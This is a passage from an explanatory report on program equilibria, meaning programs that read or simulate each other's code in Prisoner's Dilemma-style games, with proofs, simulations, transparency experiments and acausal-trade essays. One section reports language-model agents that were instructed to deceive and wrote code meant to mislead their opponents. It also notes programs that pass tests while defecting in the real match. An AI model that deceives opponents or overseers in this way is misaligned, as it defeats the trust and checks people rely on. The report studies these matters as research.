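Simulating one opponent chosen at random avoids this, and in some games it is enough. Suppose each player either gives 1 to everyone, including themselves, or keeps 2. Programs that copy a randomly chosen opponent sustain cooperation here if ε is at most one third. The method fails in games where players must punish the right player. A program that sees one opponent defect in a simulation can't tell whether that opponent defected first or was punishing the third player.

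The paper solves this by controlling the random numbers. It treats a program that makes random choices as an ordinary program whose input includes an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. The new program works as follows:

1. Count how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Call the count T.
2. If T is 0, make an opening move.
3. Otherwise, run every player's program, including this one, on the same list with the first number removed, then with the first two removed, and so on up to T.
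4. Treat the results as the first T rounds of a repeated game, and choose the next move.

Each inner run starts closer to the small number, so the runs never nest more than T deep. The program uses the results of the same runs many times. If it repeats the runs each time, its average running time is infinite for small ε, but if it stores the results, the average is at most polynomial in 1/ε.

The results are strongest when all the programs receive the same list, because they then simulate the same imaginary history. The paper proves that such programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. These include payoffs that require players to coordinate their moves through shared random numbers, which Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover.

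In exchange, the designers have to agree on a source of random numbers and on ε, and their programs have to punish anyone who uses private random numbers. Oesterheld conceded to Filan that this is a disadvantage compared with the simpler program. If the designers choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still halt, but the match no longer corresponds to an ordinary repeated game.

When each program has its own private list, it simulates the others using its own numbers. Two programs may then see different histories, and neither history shows what the opponents are about to do. In the paper's example, three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If the first defects while the others cooperate, the first gets 14 and the others get nothing. The others can protect themselves by hiring lawyers. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer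 alone can't stop a defector.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability three quarters, using a random number that is the same in all the simulations one opponent runs. Each opponent then sees it either defect every time or never. Each catches it with probability three quarters, but independently, so both hire a lawyer only nine times in sixteen. The first pirate averages 10.75, or about 10.66 if the others respond by defecting instead of hiring lawyers. Both are better than the 10 it gets from full cooperation, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium, although it can be one when the programs share a list.

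A cleverer simulation wouldn't help the pirates. The paper proves that without shared random numbers, programs can't sustain full cooperation in this game if they use each other's code only by running it and don't punish opponents by failing to halt. Nobody has worked out exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain in general.

Private numbers are enough in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's move. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here is such a game, since cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3.

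In some games it helps if only one player simulates. Suppose the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second. Sending doubles the money to $6, and the second player can keep it all or return $4. The second player submits a program that always returns the $4. The first submits a program that runs the second player's program twice, with different random numbers, and sends the money only if that program returns the $4 both times.

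A single test would not be enough to deter the second player from sometimes keeping everything. If the second player's program keeps everything with probability q, it passes one test with probability 1 − q and earns (1 − q)(2 + 4q) on average. That is $2.25 when q is one quarter, more than the $2 from always returning the money. With two tests, the average is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never above $2.

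### Running an opponent and proving things about it

Simulation can predict programs that are too complicated to analyze. Running a program requires only its code and enough computing power, while proving how it will behave requires code whose structure makes such a proof possible. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives the example of large neural networks, since proving anything about their output may be difficult or impossible.

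However, a simulation is useful only if it gives the opponent the same input as the real match. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes a program that runs its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. An opponent can defeat this test by cooperating with CooperateBot and defecting against the tester. ε-grounded FairBot avoids the problem by running the opponent against FairBot's own code, which the opponent also receives in the real match.

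How long a simulation takes depends on ε and on how long the opponent takes to run. Filan found the long chain of calls somewhat wasteful, because two proof-based programs can settle their match with one argument of fixed length. But proof is faster only if the programs have a good way to find that argument, since an exhaustive search would take far longer than 99 calls to a simple program.

The methods also fail differently. If FairBot finds no proof, it safely defects. A simulation that doesn't finish gives no prediction, so the designer has to add a time limit and a default move. The forum post's BudgetBot runs its opponent for up to one second, copies any move it returns, and otherwise defects. It therefore defects against cooperative programs that take too long to run, much as DUPOC defects when no proof fits within its budget.

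Even a simulation that finishes can give the wrong prediction if the opponent makes random choices. Suppose an opponent uses private random numbers to defect one time in ten. A simulation of it has a nine in ten chance of showing cooperation, whatever the opponent does in the real match, so ε-grounded FairBot will sometimes cooperate when the opponent defects. FairBot would not cooperate with this opponent, because no sound system proves that it always cooperates.

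Running a program once shows what it does with one input and one list of random numbers, while a proof can cover many cases at once. A single proof can show that DefectBot defects against every opponent, but someone using simulation would have to try the opponents one by one. A proof can also establish a conditional, such as CIMCIC's "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", whereas a single run shows only what the opponent does.

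This makes it hard for a simulating program to take advantage of CooperateBot. Like FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get by defecting. To do better, it would have to learn whether its opponent would still cooperate if it defected. Filan couldn't see what the program should simulate to find this out, since a version of it that defects is a different program, and the opponent may treat the two differently. Oesterheld answered that the question is clearer if programs can run each other but can't read each other's code. One could then replace each of the opponent's calls to the program with a fixed move and see how the opponent responds.

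### When a simulation is already a proof

Duclaux and colleagues describe simulation and proof as "two sides of the same coin". A record of a finished run lists every step of the calculation, so it can be converted into a proof in PA that the program gives that output for that input. In that sense, a program that simulates its opponent is constructing a proof by one fixed method.

The distinction becomes even less clear if the program takes shortcuts. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a program could first pass its opponent's code through a compiler that simplifies the calculation, instead of running the code directly. For two ε-grounded FairBots, the compiler could detect that the programs only call each other until one cooperates outright, and that every run above it copies the move. It could then replace the chain with the instruction "cooperate". Filan replied that the compiler is "checking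 for some proofs". Oesterheld agreed, but said that it would look only for specific kinds of proof, without needing a general search.

The compiler's conclusion holds for chains of every length, which no single run can show. So the important difference is between following a calculation and reasoning about it.

The forum post describes a method between the two. Its program edits the opponent's code so that every call to the program returns C, then checks whether any path through the edited code leads to D. ε-grounded FairBot passes because one branch always cooperates and the other copies a move that is now always C. The check needs no nested runs.

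But two copies of this program defect against each other. Each inspects its opponent without running it, so the edit has no call to replace, and the check can't determine what the opponent will do. The edit removes the circular reasoning only when that reasoning takes the form of a simulation.

### A proving program against a simulating one

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that programs that use proofs can cooperate with programs that use simulation. The simplest case is CIMCIC against ε-grounded FairBot. ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or simulates CIMCIC and copies its move, so it cooperates if CIMCIC does. CIMCIC looks for a short proof of this conditional and finds one, so both programs cooperate.

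The original FairBot has to prove that its opponent cooperates, and it can't assume anything about its own move when doing so, so the argument needs Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. If P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, both branches of its opponent's code return C, so P is true.
3. PA can verify both steps from the code, so by Löb's theorem it proves P, and both programs cooperate.

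PA can handle the random choice by treating the random numbers as input and checking the two branches separately.

These matches involve no regress, because the proving program never runs its opponent and the simulating program makes at most one nested call. However, that call includes the proving program's whole proof search, so a simulating program with a short time limit might time out and defect.

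PrudentBot needs an adjustment because it cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against DefectBot, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. In the note's version, PrudentBot instead accepts a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot then cooperate if θ is no more than 1 − ε. For example, when ε is 0.01, they cooperate if θ is 0.99, but if θ is 0.995, PrudentBot defects and its opponent loses 0.01 on average.

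If θ is suitable and ε is at most two thirds, any two of these four programs form an equilibrium in which both cooperate. CliqueBot defects against all four because their texts differ from its own. Designers who want cooperation therefore don't have to agree on a method of prediction, as long as each chooses one that responds to behavior rather than text.

### Agents that might be the copy

For an agent that chooses by comparing its options, it matters whether others predict it by simulation or by proof, because only a simulation runs the agent.

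Suppose such an agent plays against ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01. In 99 matches out of 100, FairBot runs a copy of the agent to see what it will do, while the original makes the actual move. Both get the same input, so the agent can't tell which one it is. If it is the copy, cooperating makes FairBot cooperate, which raises the original's payoff by 3. If it is the original, cooperating lowers its payoff by 1. An agent that cares about the original's payoff should therefore cooperate if it thinks the chance that it is the copy is more than one in four, and here that chance is about one half.

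Even a causal decision theorist can accept this argument, because the copy's move affects FairBot through ordinary causation. The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor works by running a copy of the agent. Taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent is the copy, and costs the agent $1,000 if it is the original. An agent that thinks it has even a 1% chance of being the copy should therefore take one box.

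*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a method of cooperation based on this uncertainty. Two agents have a device that simulates their match and shows them the result before they act. If the device runs only one simulation, both agents still defect, because agents that have seen a simulation know that they are real and that their moves can't change what the other agent saw.

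The device works better if the simulated agents can also use it, as can the agents they simulate, and so on. To keep this from going on forever, the device has a 1% chance of not running each time it is used. An agent sees the results of some number of matches nested inside its own, but it can't tell whether its own match is nested inside another. However many results it has seen, there is a 1% chance that its match is the real one.

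Suppose each agent cooperates until it sees the other defect, and defects after that. An agent that defects first gets 3 if its match is real. If its match is a simulation, the other agent sees the defection and defects in every match outside that simulation, including the real one, so the real payoff is at most 0. Defecting first is therefore worth at most 0.03 on average, while cooperating is worth 2.

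Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly without a fixed end. As in repeated games, cooperation is not the only equilibrium. For example, one agent could demand that the other accept being exploited whenever the number of nested matches is a multiple of ten, and threaten to defect from then on if it refuses.

The incentive to cooperate also depends on two assumptions about the agents. First, they must be unable to tell a simulation from the real match, or they could cooperate in simulations and defect in reality. Second, a simulated agent must care about the payoff in the real match and not about what happens in the simulation.

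Oesterheld told Filan that the possibility of being simulated can even be a reason to cooperate with CooperateBot. A designer might choose at random between submitting CooperateBot and submitting a second program. The second program simulates its opponent playing against CooperateBot and cooperates only if the opponent cooperated there. An agent that seems to be playing CooperateBot may therefore be in that simulation, and if it defects, the second program will defect against it. This is a good reason to be cautious about defecting when the designer knows the theory, but not when the opponent is an object that nobody designed to respond to predictions.

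A proof gives the agent no such reason to cooperate. FairBot's proof is a list of statements about the agent's code, and FairBot can find it without running the agent. Only a proof that included every step of the agent's calculation would resemble a run, and the proofs that rely on Löb's theorem don't do this. An agent that finds itself choosing a move against FairBot can therefore be sure it is the original. A causal decision theorist in this position defects, so FairBot does too, and both get 0.

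## When agents know only part of each other's workings

An agent needs another agent's complete code to predict it by proof or simulation, and few agents publish theirs. Oesterheld raised a further doubt when he asked Filan, "in practice, what programs can one really prove things about?" Rice's theorem rules out any method that works for every program. Neural networks are especially hard to read because their behavior depends on millions of numbers. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* points out that these numbers mean nothing to another agent.

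Filan replied that the proofs stand in for "good beliefs about each other that may or may not be exactly proofs", and Oesterheld said he reads the work the same way. On this reading, the theory applies to real agents only if something like Löb's theorem holds for beliefs. Payor's lemma is the closest candidate so far, but it requires a proof of how each agent's code responds to its beliefs. An agent that has seen only part of the code may not be able to find that proof.

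People who write programs for these games often use checks much weaker than proof. Filan took part in a tournament of short JavaScript programs that could read one another's code, and many of them only searched the opponent's text for a phrase that promised cooperation. Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament in which, he thought, the winning program contained the words that other programs searched for and defected anyway.

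### Institutions with published rules

Critch and colleagues had organizations in mind as well as software. One company can read another's bylaws, much as one program reads another's code. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a government announcing in advance that it doesn't negotiate with terrorists. He added that the German government could in principle look through the social media profiles of everyone who works for the US government. Laws, constitutions and staff reveal something about how an institution decides, though far less than source code would.

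Agents may also have reasons to hide how they decide. Oesterheld noted that trading firms keep their algorithms secret because one firm's gain is usually another's loss. In many auctions, the auctioneer publishes the rule for choosing a winner, but the bidders don't publish their strategies.

Openness can even end cooperation. Critch and colleagues warn that some institutions, like two CUPODs with small budgets, may cooperate only because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection. Once these institutions open their records, each may come to expect the other to defect, and so defect itself. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to adopt a policy like DUPOC's before revealing their inner workings.

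Critch and colleagues think self-fulfilling predictions of cooperation could also arise between institutions that have imperfect knowledge of each other. They point to their result about programs that cooperate with probability *q*. But those programs can read all of each other's code, and the only uncertainty is about a random number, so the result doesn't cover a company that has read only half of another's rules.

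They also argue that a Nash equilibrium requires players to understand each other to some extent, since each must correctly expect the other's move. Players who can learn that much could often reveal binding policies too, and so reach a better outcome. This argument seems hasty, because expecting one particular move takes less information than knowing how an institution would respond to every alternative, and cooperation in a program game is stable only because of those responses.

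### A belief in place of the code

Duclaux and colleagues, motivated by the oversight of AI systems, built a model of partial knowledge. Each player submits a program from a fixed list that both players know. Each submitted program then receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program on the list. A *transparency map* determines this belief from the program the opponent actually submitted.

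If the map always gives probability 1 to the right program, the game is the usual program game. If the map gives the same belief whatever the opponent submits, a program gets no information about the opponent's choice, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move. An earlier model, in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, gives each program only a single number measuring how similar the two programs are. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce cooperation between language models.

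DUPOC needs a new rule in this setting because it doesn't know whose cooperation to prove. For each candidate, the new version searches for a proof that the candidate cooperates with it. It then adds up the probabilities of the candidates for which it found a proof, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed threshold, called its caution.

This version is exploitable. Suppose its caution is 0.8, and the map gives 90% to CooperateBot and 10% to DefectBot whichever of the two the opponent submits. The program proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so its total is 0.9 and it cooperates. If the opponent submits DefectBot, the opponent gets 3 and the program gets −1. The rules of the game fix the map, so the opponent can do this every time and the belief will still give DefectBot only 10%.

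More caution would help here, but even when DUPOC is certain of its opponent's identity, it can cooperate with an opponent that defects. The proofs concern what a candidate does when it knows exactly whom it faces, and in the real match the opponent may have only a vague belief about that. Suppose an opponent cooperates when it is sure it faces this version of DUPOC, and otherwise defects. If DUPOC knows exactly whom it faces and the opponent has no information about whom it faces, DUPOC proves that the opponent would cooperate if it were sure, and so cooperates, while the opponent defects because it isn't sure.

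### Deviations that nobody can see

The tournament winner that Oesterheld recalled shows that partial knowledge can be worthless. If the other programs check a program only for certain words, its designer can change the move it makes while leaving those words in place.

Duclaux and colleagues give a general definition. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive and any action, some other program takes that action on that belief and looks exactly the same to the opponent. They then prove:

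If both players can deviate without being detected, the program equilibria in which nobody randomizes have exactly the same outcomes as the original game's Nash equilibria in which nobody randomizes.

To see why, suppose that one player's move in a program equilibrium is not the best reply to the other's. That player could switch to a program that makes the best reply and looks the same to the other program. The other program would receive the same belief as before and make the same move, so the player would gain by switching, which is impossible in an equilibrium. Both players must therefore be making their best replies. Conversely, programs that ignore their input can reproduce any equilibrium of the original game.

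In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection is left, even if just one player has undetectable deviations. The first half of the argument applies to each player separately, so the player with undetectable deviations defects in any such equilibrium. The other player can get at least 0 by submitting DefectBot, so they won't accept −1 and also defect.

The condition is demanding because every group of programs that look alike must contain at least one program for each action. With eight programs and two actions, it can hold only if the opponent can distinguish at most four groups.

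For example, a player might learn only how the opponent's program behaves on a set of test inputs. The opponent can then submit a program that passes every test and does something else on all other inputs. Tests can deter defection only if the program can't distinguish them from the real match, as with agents that might be simulations.

### Eight programs with full information

The theorem covers cases where knowledge of the opponent is useless. To study what lies between that and full transparency, Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with a library of eight programs. Four of them are familiar: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. The other four run the opponent against simple programs before they choose:

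| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | Copies the opponent's move against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Plays the opposite of the opponent's move against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent |

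The first experiments use full transparency and the payoffs of this report's standard example. A player may choose a program at random, with fixed probabilities. The researchers listed every *extreme* equilibrium, meaning those from which all others can be formed by mixing, and found 21, which fall into three groups.

| Group | Extreme equilibria | What each player may submit | Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff |
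|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | DUPOC alone, or DUPOC mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3), EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | DefectBot alone, or DefectBot (2/3) with OBot (1/3) | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DUPOC with probability at least 1/9, because otherwise a player could earn more than the cooperative payoff of 2 by switching to DefectBot or OBot. DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from DUPOC or TitForTatBot, so CooperateBot's probability can be at most 2/3. OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from DUPOC, so when CooperateBot's probability is 2/3, TitForTatBot's can be at most 2/9. That leaves at least 1/9 for DUPOC.

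Duclaux and colleagues next asked which equilibrium a population would reach. They simulated replicator dynamics, in which a program's share of the population grows whenever it earns more than the average. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every run, with a final share between 15% and 100%. In 955 runs, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot also survived, because the three programs all cooperate with one another and earn the same.

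DUPOC's success depends partly on which agents it meets. In an evenly mixed population, the published outcomes give DUPOC an average payoff of 1.875 per match, the highest of the eight agents, and DefectBot 0.75. DUPOC gets the maximum payoff of 3 in three of its eight matches, because DBot, EBot and CUPOD cooperate while it defects.

Two of those three outcomes depend on an assumption about what DUPOC can prove. DBot and EBot cooperate with DUPOC because it defects against DefectBot, which it does only because its proof search fails. The main results are based on the assumption that DUPOC can't prove this failure within its budget, but whether it can depends on the bounded consistency problem. If it can, DUPOC cooperates with both DBot and EBot, the equilibria form five groups instead of three, and 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 were still at full defection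 when the simulation ended.

The researchers also tried removing CUPOD from the library, adding two "troll" programs to the original eight, and then adding two more that try to prove conditionals, one of them CIMCIC. All the libraries had three groups of equilibria with the same chances of mutual cooperation, and every population reached full cooperation except in the library of ten, where 97.5% did. One of the trolls cooperates with everyone except DUPOC, which helps DefectBot and hurts DUPOC.

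The minimum share for DUPOC is less robust. CIMCIC cooperates with itself and can't be exploited, so in the library of twelve, two players who both submit CIMCIC are in equilibrium without DUPOC. Adding CliqueBot, which is in none of the libraries, would have the same effect. Cooperation in these games needs a program that rewards cooperators and can't be exploited, and only DUPOC meets both conditions among the original eight.

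### Lowering the transparency

In the second set of experiments, each of the eight programs receives a belief about who its opponent is, with a probability for each candidate. It works out what it would do if it knew it was facing each candidate, and cooperates if the candidates it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least its caution. All programs in a given game have the same caution.

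The beliefs spread probability over programs that resemble the real opponent. Duclaux and colleagues measured resemblance by behavior and by syntax. The behavioral measure counts the opponents against which two programs make different moves. The syntactic measure counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the code. A separate setting controls how widely the probability spreads.

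They measured transparency as the average fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity removed by one signal drawn at random from the belief. Eight equally likely programs give three bits of uncertainty, so at a transparency of 0.5 a signal removes 1.5 bits on average. They varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and calculated all the equilibria at each step.

Full cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With a caution of 0.8 and the behavioral measure, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium exists, and every simulated population reaches it. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is possible.

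| Caution | Behavioral measure | Syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Above these thresholds, every population reaches full cooperation, although mutual defection is also still an equilibrium. Below them, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency under the behavioral measure. In those ranges, populations cycle endlessly among CUPOD, DUPOC, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both players cooperate in about a fifth of matches.

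Below full transparency, the beliefs give every program on the list some probability, including DefectBot. A DUPOC with a caution of 1 therefore never cooperates until it is certain of its opponent's identity, which explains the last row of the table.

Under both measures, a program resembles itself more than it resembles any other, so at any transparency above zero the belief gives the highest probability to the real opponent. A program that picked the most probable candidate would therefore always identify its opponent correctly. The eight programs instead only add up probabilities and compare the total with their caution, so the thresholds show how concentrated a belief must be before a cautious rule acts on it, not how much information cooperation requires. The theorem about undetectable deviations applies to these experiments only at zero transparency, because at every other level no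 two programs look exactly alike.

The clean thresholds also depend on the assumption about DUPOC's proofs. If DUPOC can prove that its own search fails, full cooperation still prevails at high transparency, but when caution is high, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency. The researchers tested other libraries only at full transparency, so nobody knows whether the thresholds would hold for other programs. They also leave open whether more transparency helps in general. It lets programs detect deviations they would otherwise miss, but it also changes the beliefs every program receives, which may change what the programs do.

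### Opponents made of numbers

All these programs are a few lines long. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, consider agents whose behavior depends on numerical parameters, as a neural network's does. In their simplest model, each player chooses one number. A player's probability of cooperating rises with the sum of their own number and γ times the opponent's number, where γ is a constant called the coupling. Each player repeatedly adjusts their number by a small step in the direction that raises their own payoff.

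Without coupling, both players drift toward defection. Enough coupling makes them drift toward cooperation instead, because a player who becomes more cooperative makes the opponent more cooperative too. With the payoffs used here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 3. When the two players' numbers are equal, if a small increase in one player's number raises that player's probability of cooperating by *s*, it raises the opponent's by γ*s*. The player gains 3γ*s* and loses *s*, so the increase benefits the player if γ is above the threshold of one third. This agrees with the general formula that Todorov and colleagues prove for players who start near a 50% chance of cooperating.

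Cooperation reached this way need not be an equilibrium. Suppose γ is 0.5 and both numbers have risen to a maximum of 10, so that both players almost certainly cooperate and get 2. A player who jumped to −10 would get about 2.97, because that player would almost certainly defect while the opponent still cooperated more than 99% of the time. The players don't discover this because they move in small steps, and every small step away from 10 lowers their payoff. Todorov and colleagues therefore check separately whether an end point is an equilibrium.

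They also replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network that learned how strongly to respond to the opponent. Training led to high payoffs when the response strength started above the threshold, but not reliably when it started at zero.

The model assumes that every parameter is visible and that each player's behavior responds to the other's parameters, without the players reasoning about each other. It shows that such dependence can exist without any proof, but doesn't explain how an agent could predict its opponent's behavior from a million parameters.

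### Language models as readers of code

Language models can read unfamiliar programs and guess what they will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well twelve models do this, using 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models read each program's code and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the programs to check the predictions.

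The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, its accuracy fell only to 84.2%, so the models were mostly following the program's logic. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict. Newer models would probably score higher.

Even with a much better score, an agent that relied on these predictions instead of sound proofs could lose whenever a prediction was wrong. The people who wrote the 239 programs were also not trying to mislead a reader, but an opponent in a program game has a strong incentive to write code that the reader gets wrong.

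In a second experiment, agents based on the Kimi K2 model wrote programs to play against each other over ten rounds of revision. Each program received the opponent's code as input, and before each revision the agents could inspect the opponent's previous program. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first round. After that they relied mainly on the history of moves, often playing in a tit-for-tat style. The agents themselves kept responding to the opponent's programs when they revised their own. A language model acting as judge found no reaction to the opponent's previous program in only 9.9% of their later programs. Each match lasted ten moves, so a program could reward and punish its opponent without reading any code, which it can't do in a game with a single move.

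The agents' instructions also mattered. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. Only the last group often wrote code designed to mislead. In an evolutionary simulation based on average payoffs, both the cooperative group and the deceptive group could be stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so readable code alone didn't eliminate deception.

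*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* makes opponents easier to read by expressing each agent's whole strategy as source code instead of network weights. A language model rewrites each agent's code in response to the other's. The method solved several simple coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together on a grid.

Neither paper uses formal proofs. Todorov and colleagues suggest another direction for future work, in which agents certify particular properties of themselves instead of disclosing every parameter. Each agent would then find the proofs about its own code, which it knows best, and the other agent would only have to check them. The other agent would still need assurance that the certified program is the one that will run.

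## Is influence through proofs stronger than influence through simulation?

Critch believes that proofs have the stronger effect because "simulations are just a special case of proofs". He says this in the comments on his early 2026 essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, where he considers how people's actions might matter beyond their ordinary consequences, either because someone is simulating our world and watching how we behave or because others are writing proofs about us without running a simulation.

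The record of a finished simulation is in effect a proof, so proofs as a whole carry at least as much influence as simulations. This doesn't show that they carry more, because it would be true even if the only way to find a proof were to run the program. Answering that question requires comparing simulations with proofs that reason about an agent without following its calculation step by step.

Influence through proofs might be "stronger" in that it is easier to bring about, is more certain, reaches more agents, or depends more on each agent's choice. These can conflict, since a proof about a million agents reaches all of them but may depend very little on any one agent's choice.

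### The cost of an argument and of a simulation

Critch gave a fuller version of his case in *Acausal normalcy* (2023), which responds to a common story about two civilizations, A and B, that can never exchange signals. In the story, A simulates B, which is simulating A, which is simulating B, and so on, and they reach a deal through these nested simulations. For example, if A cares about animal welfare and B about beautiful paperclips, A makes some paperclips and B gives some animals happy lives.

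Critch agrees that A and B could have something to offer each other, but argues in *Acausal normalcy* that simulation is an inefficient way to reach the deal. Nested simulations run out of memory because each has to wait for the one inside it to finish. A and B could instead each write a finite, self-supporting argument about the other, as Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma allow.

The simplest simulations never end, but ε-grounded programs avoid this by occasionally cooperating outright. One reader of Critch's essay added that simulators needn't nest their simulations, since they can fill in the result of an inner simulation from a separate one. The reader expected civilizations to use both simulation and reasoning, because each has diminishing returns.

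A short argument can also take a lot of computation to find. A review of *Acausal normalcy* agrees that acausal trade would usually rely on abstract reasoning instead of literal simulation. But the reviewer is "very much unconvinced" that Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma are the right model, because proof search is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond FairBots in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reviewer expects some other mathematical justification for this kind of cooperation.

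Whether reasoning or simulation takes less computation depends on what one is predicting. A ten-line program is easy to run a hundred times, but simulating a whole civilization even once would take enormous resources. Reasoning could take far less if civilizations follow general patterns. One participant in the discussion compared this to predicting a country's behavior from its government, culture and economy, without following each person. Another doubted that such patterns are fully general, and suspected that trading with arbitrary partners would require a perfectly accurate simulation.

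Nobody can settle that disagreement yet. But even if the optimist is right, a forecast based on general patterns lacks the guarantee of a formal proof, which is what makes FairBot safe. So Critch has a good case that reasoning about a civilization would take less computation than simulating it, but not that proving things about it would.

Simulations may also require fewer resources from a trader than they seem to. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* argues that people who simulate a world for entertainment or social science would learn who holds power there, what those in power value and whether they want to trade. They could then sell this information to anyone interested in acausal trade.

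### One argument for many partners

Critch then argues that dealing with one partner at a time is wasteful. If many civilizations value the same thing, a civilization that produces it can earn a reward from all of them. It does better to work out what the whole "acausal economy" values than to study a single partner. It can also partly influence what the others come to value or tolerate, for example by refusing certain trades. Critch concludes that agreement on norms matters more than trades between pairs.

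Critch thinks moral philosophers have long been doing something similar. They ask whether a norm would hold up if everyone reflected on it in the same way, and support it if it would. He compares this to Payor's lemma, which also avoids an endless regress. He expects the resulting norms to concern boundaries, such as getting someone's consent before entering their home or, on a larger scale, alien civilizations getting our consent before visiting Earth.

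The comparison with the lemma is loose. The lemma applies to Critch's three agents because their code guarantees how they will respond to a proof, but moral philosophers have no such guarantee about how anyone will respond.

*Schelling Goodness* gives a different reason to expect agreement, based on Schelling points, which are choices people can coordinate on because they stand out. Suppose two people agree to meet in Paris tomorrow but lose all communication before choosing a time or place. Critch guesses that most readers will pick the Eiffel Tower at noon. If ten strangers are also trying to join them, the guess becomes safer, because the most common choice in a large group is easier to predict than one person's choice. People who know this are more willing to make the trip, which makes the guess safer still.

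Critch applies the same reasoning to questions such as "Is stealing good or bad?" He asks what most members of all successful civilizations would answer if they were all trying to give the same answer. He argues that they would say "bad", because it is easy to see how a rule against stealing helps groups of any size function, while arguing for the opposite rule requires contrived examples.

The answer still depends on who is in the population. A longtime Parisian replied that they had thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* imagines that most civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason we don't know. There would then be a norm against them, and we would be breaking it without knowing. One argument can apply to many partners only if it relies on facts that hold for all of them.

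### Doubts about the norms

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, asked why civilizations would settle on norms when each might instead write down its values as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and merge it with everyone else's. He added that many of the parties might be AIs that other civilizations had accidentally created with unintended values, which would make the whole economy harder to reason about.

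Critch replied that merging requires norms too. The parties would have to decide whether to add or multiply their utility functions, and how to deal with a partner that had exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share. They would also have to check that no group of civilizations could do better by uniting against the result. The reply shows that merging can't replace every norm, but it doesn't show that a civilization could work out from a distance which norms the others had chosen.

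Other readers doubted that powerful civilizations would have any reason to cooperate with weak ones. One asked why aliens would need our consent to visit when we can contribute so little. A commenter on *acausal normalcy* at the Effective Altruism Forum thought that more powerful beings gain less from cooperating. Uncertainty about its relative power might give a being a reason to be careful, but the commenter saw no reason for this to cancel the difference in power exactly.

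Wei Dai returned to the subject in 2026 with an example from programming. When one of his coding agents goes wrong, he shuts it down and takes back its resources, and his agents do the same to the agents below them. A civilization organized this way might consider stealing good, or never think of it as a moral question. Critch asked how often Wei Dai intervened. Critch thought that if he intervened at more than half of the opportunities, it would be strange to call the program a separate agent that one could steal from.

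At the end of the exchange, Critch confirmed that only the civilizations in his thought experiment are trying to agree, and that real ones may recognize a norm without following it. He recalled communities where everyone would have said that the expected answer about premarital sex was "bad", although most people were having it.

A civilization that correctly identifies such a norm has learned what others would say in a coordination game. Following the norm gives it influence only if others treat it better for doing so, just as FairBot cooperates when it proves that its opponent cooperates. Critch argues that following widely recognized norms makes a civilization easier to deal with, which is plausible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will respond.

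### Sharing a contract instead of a model

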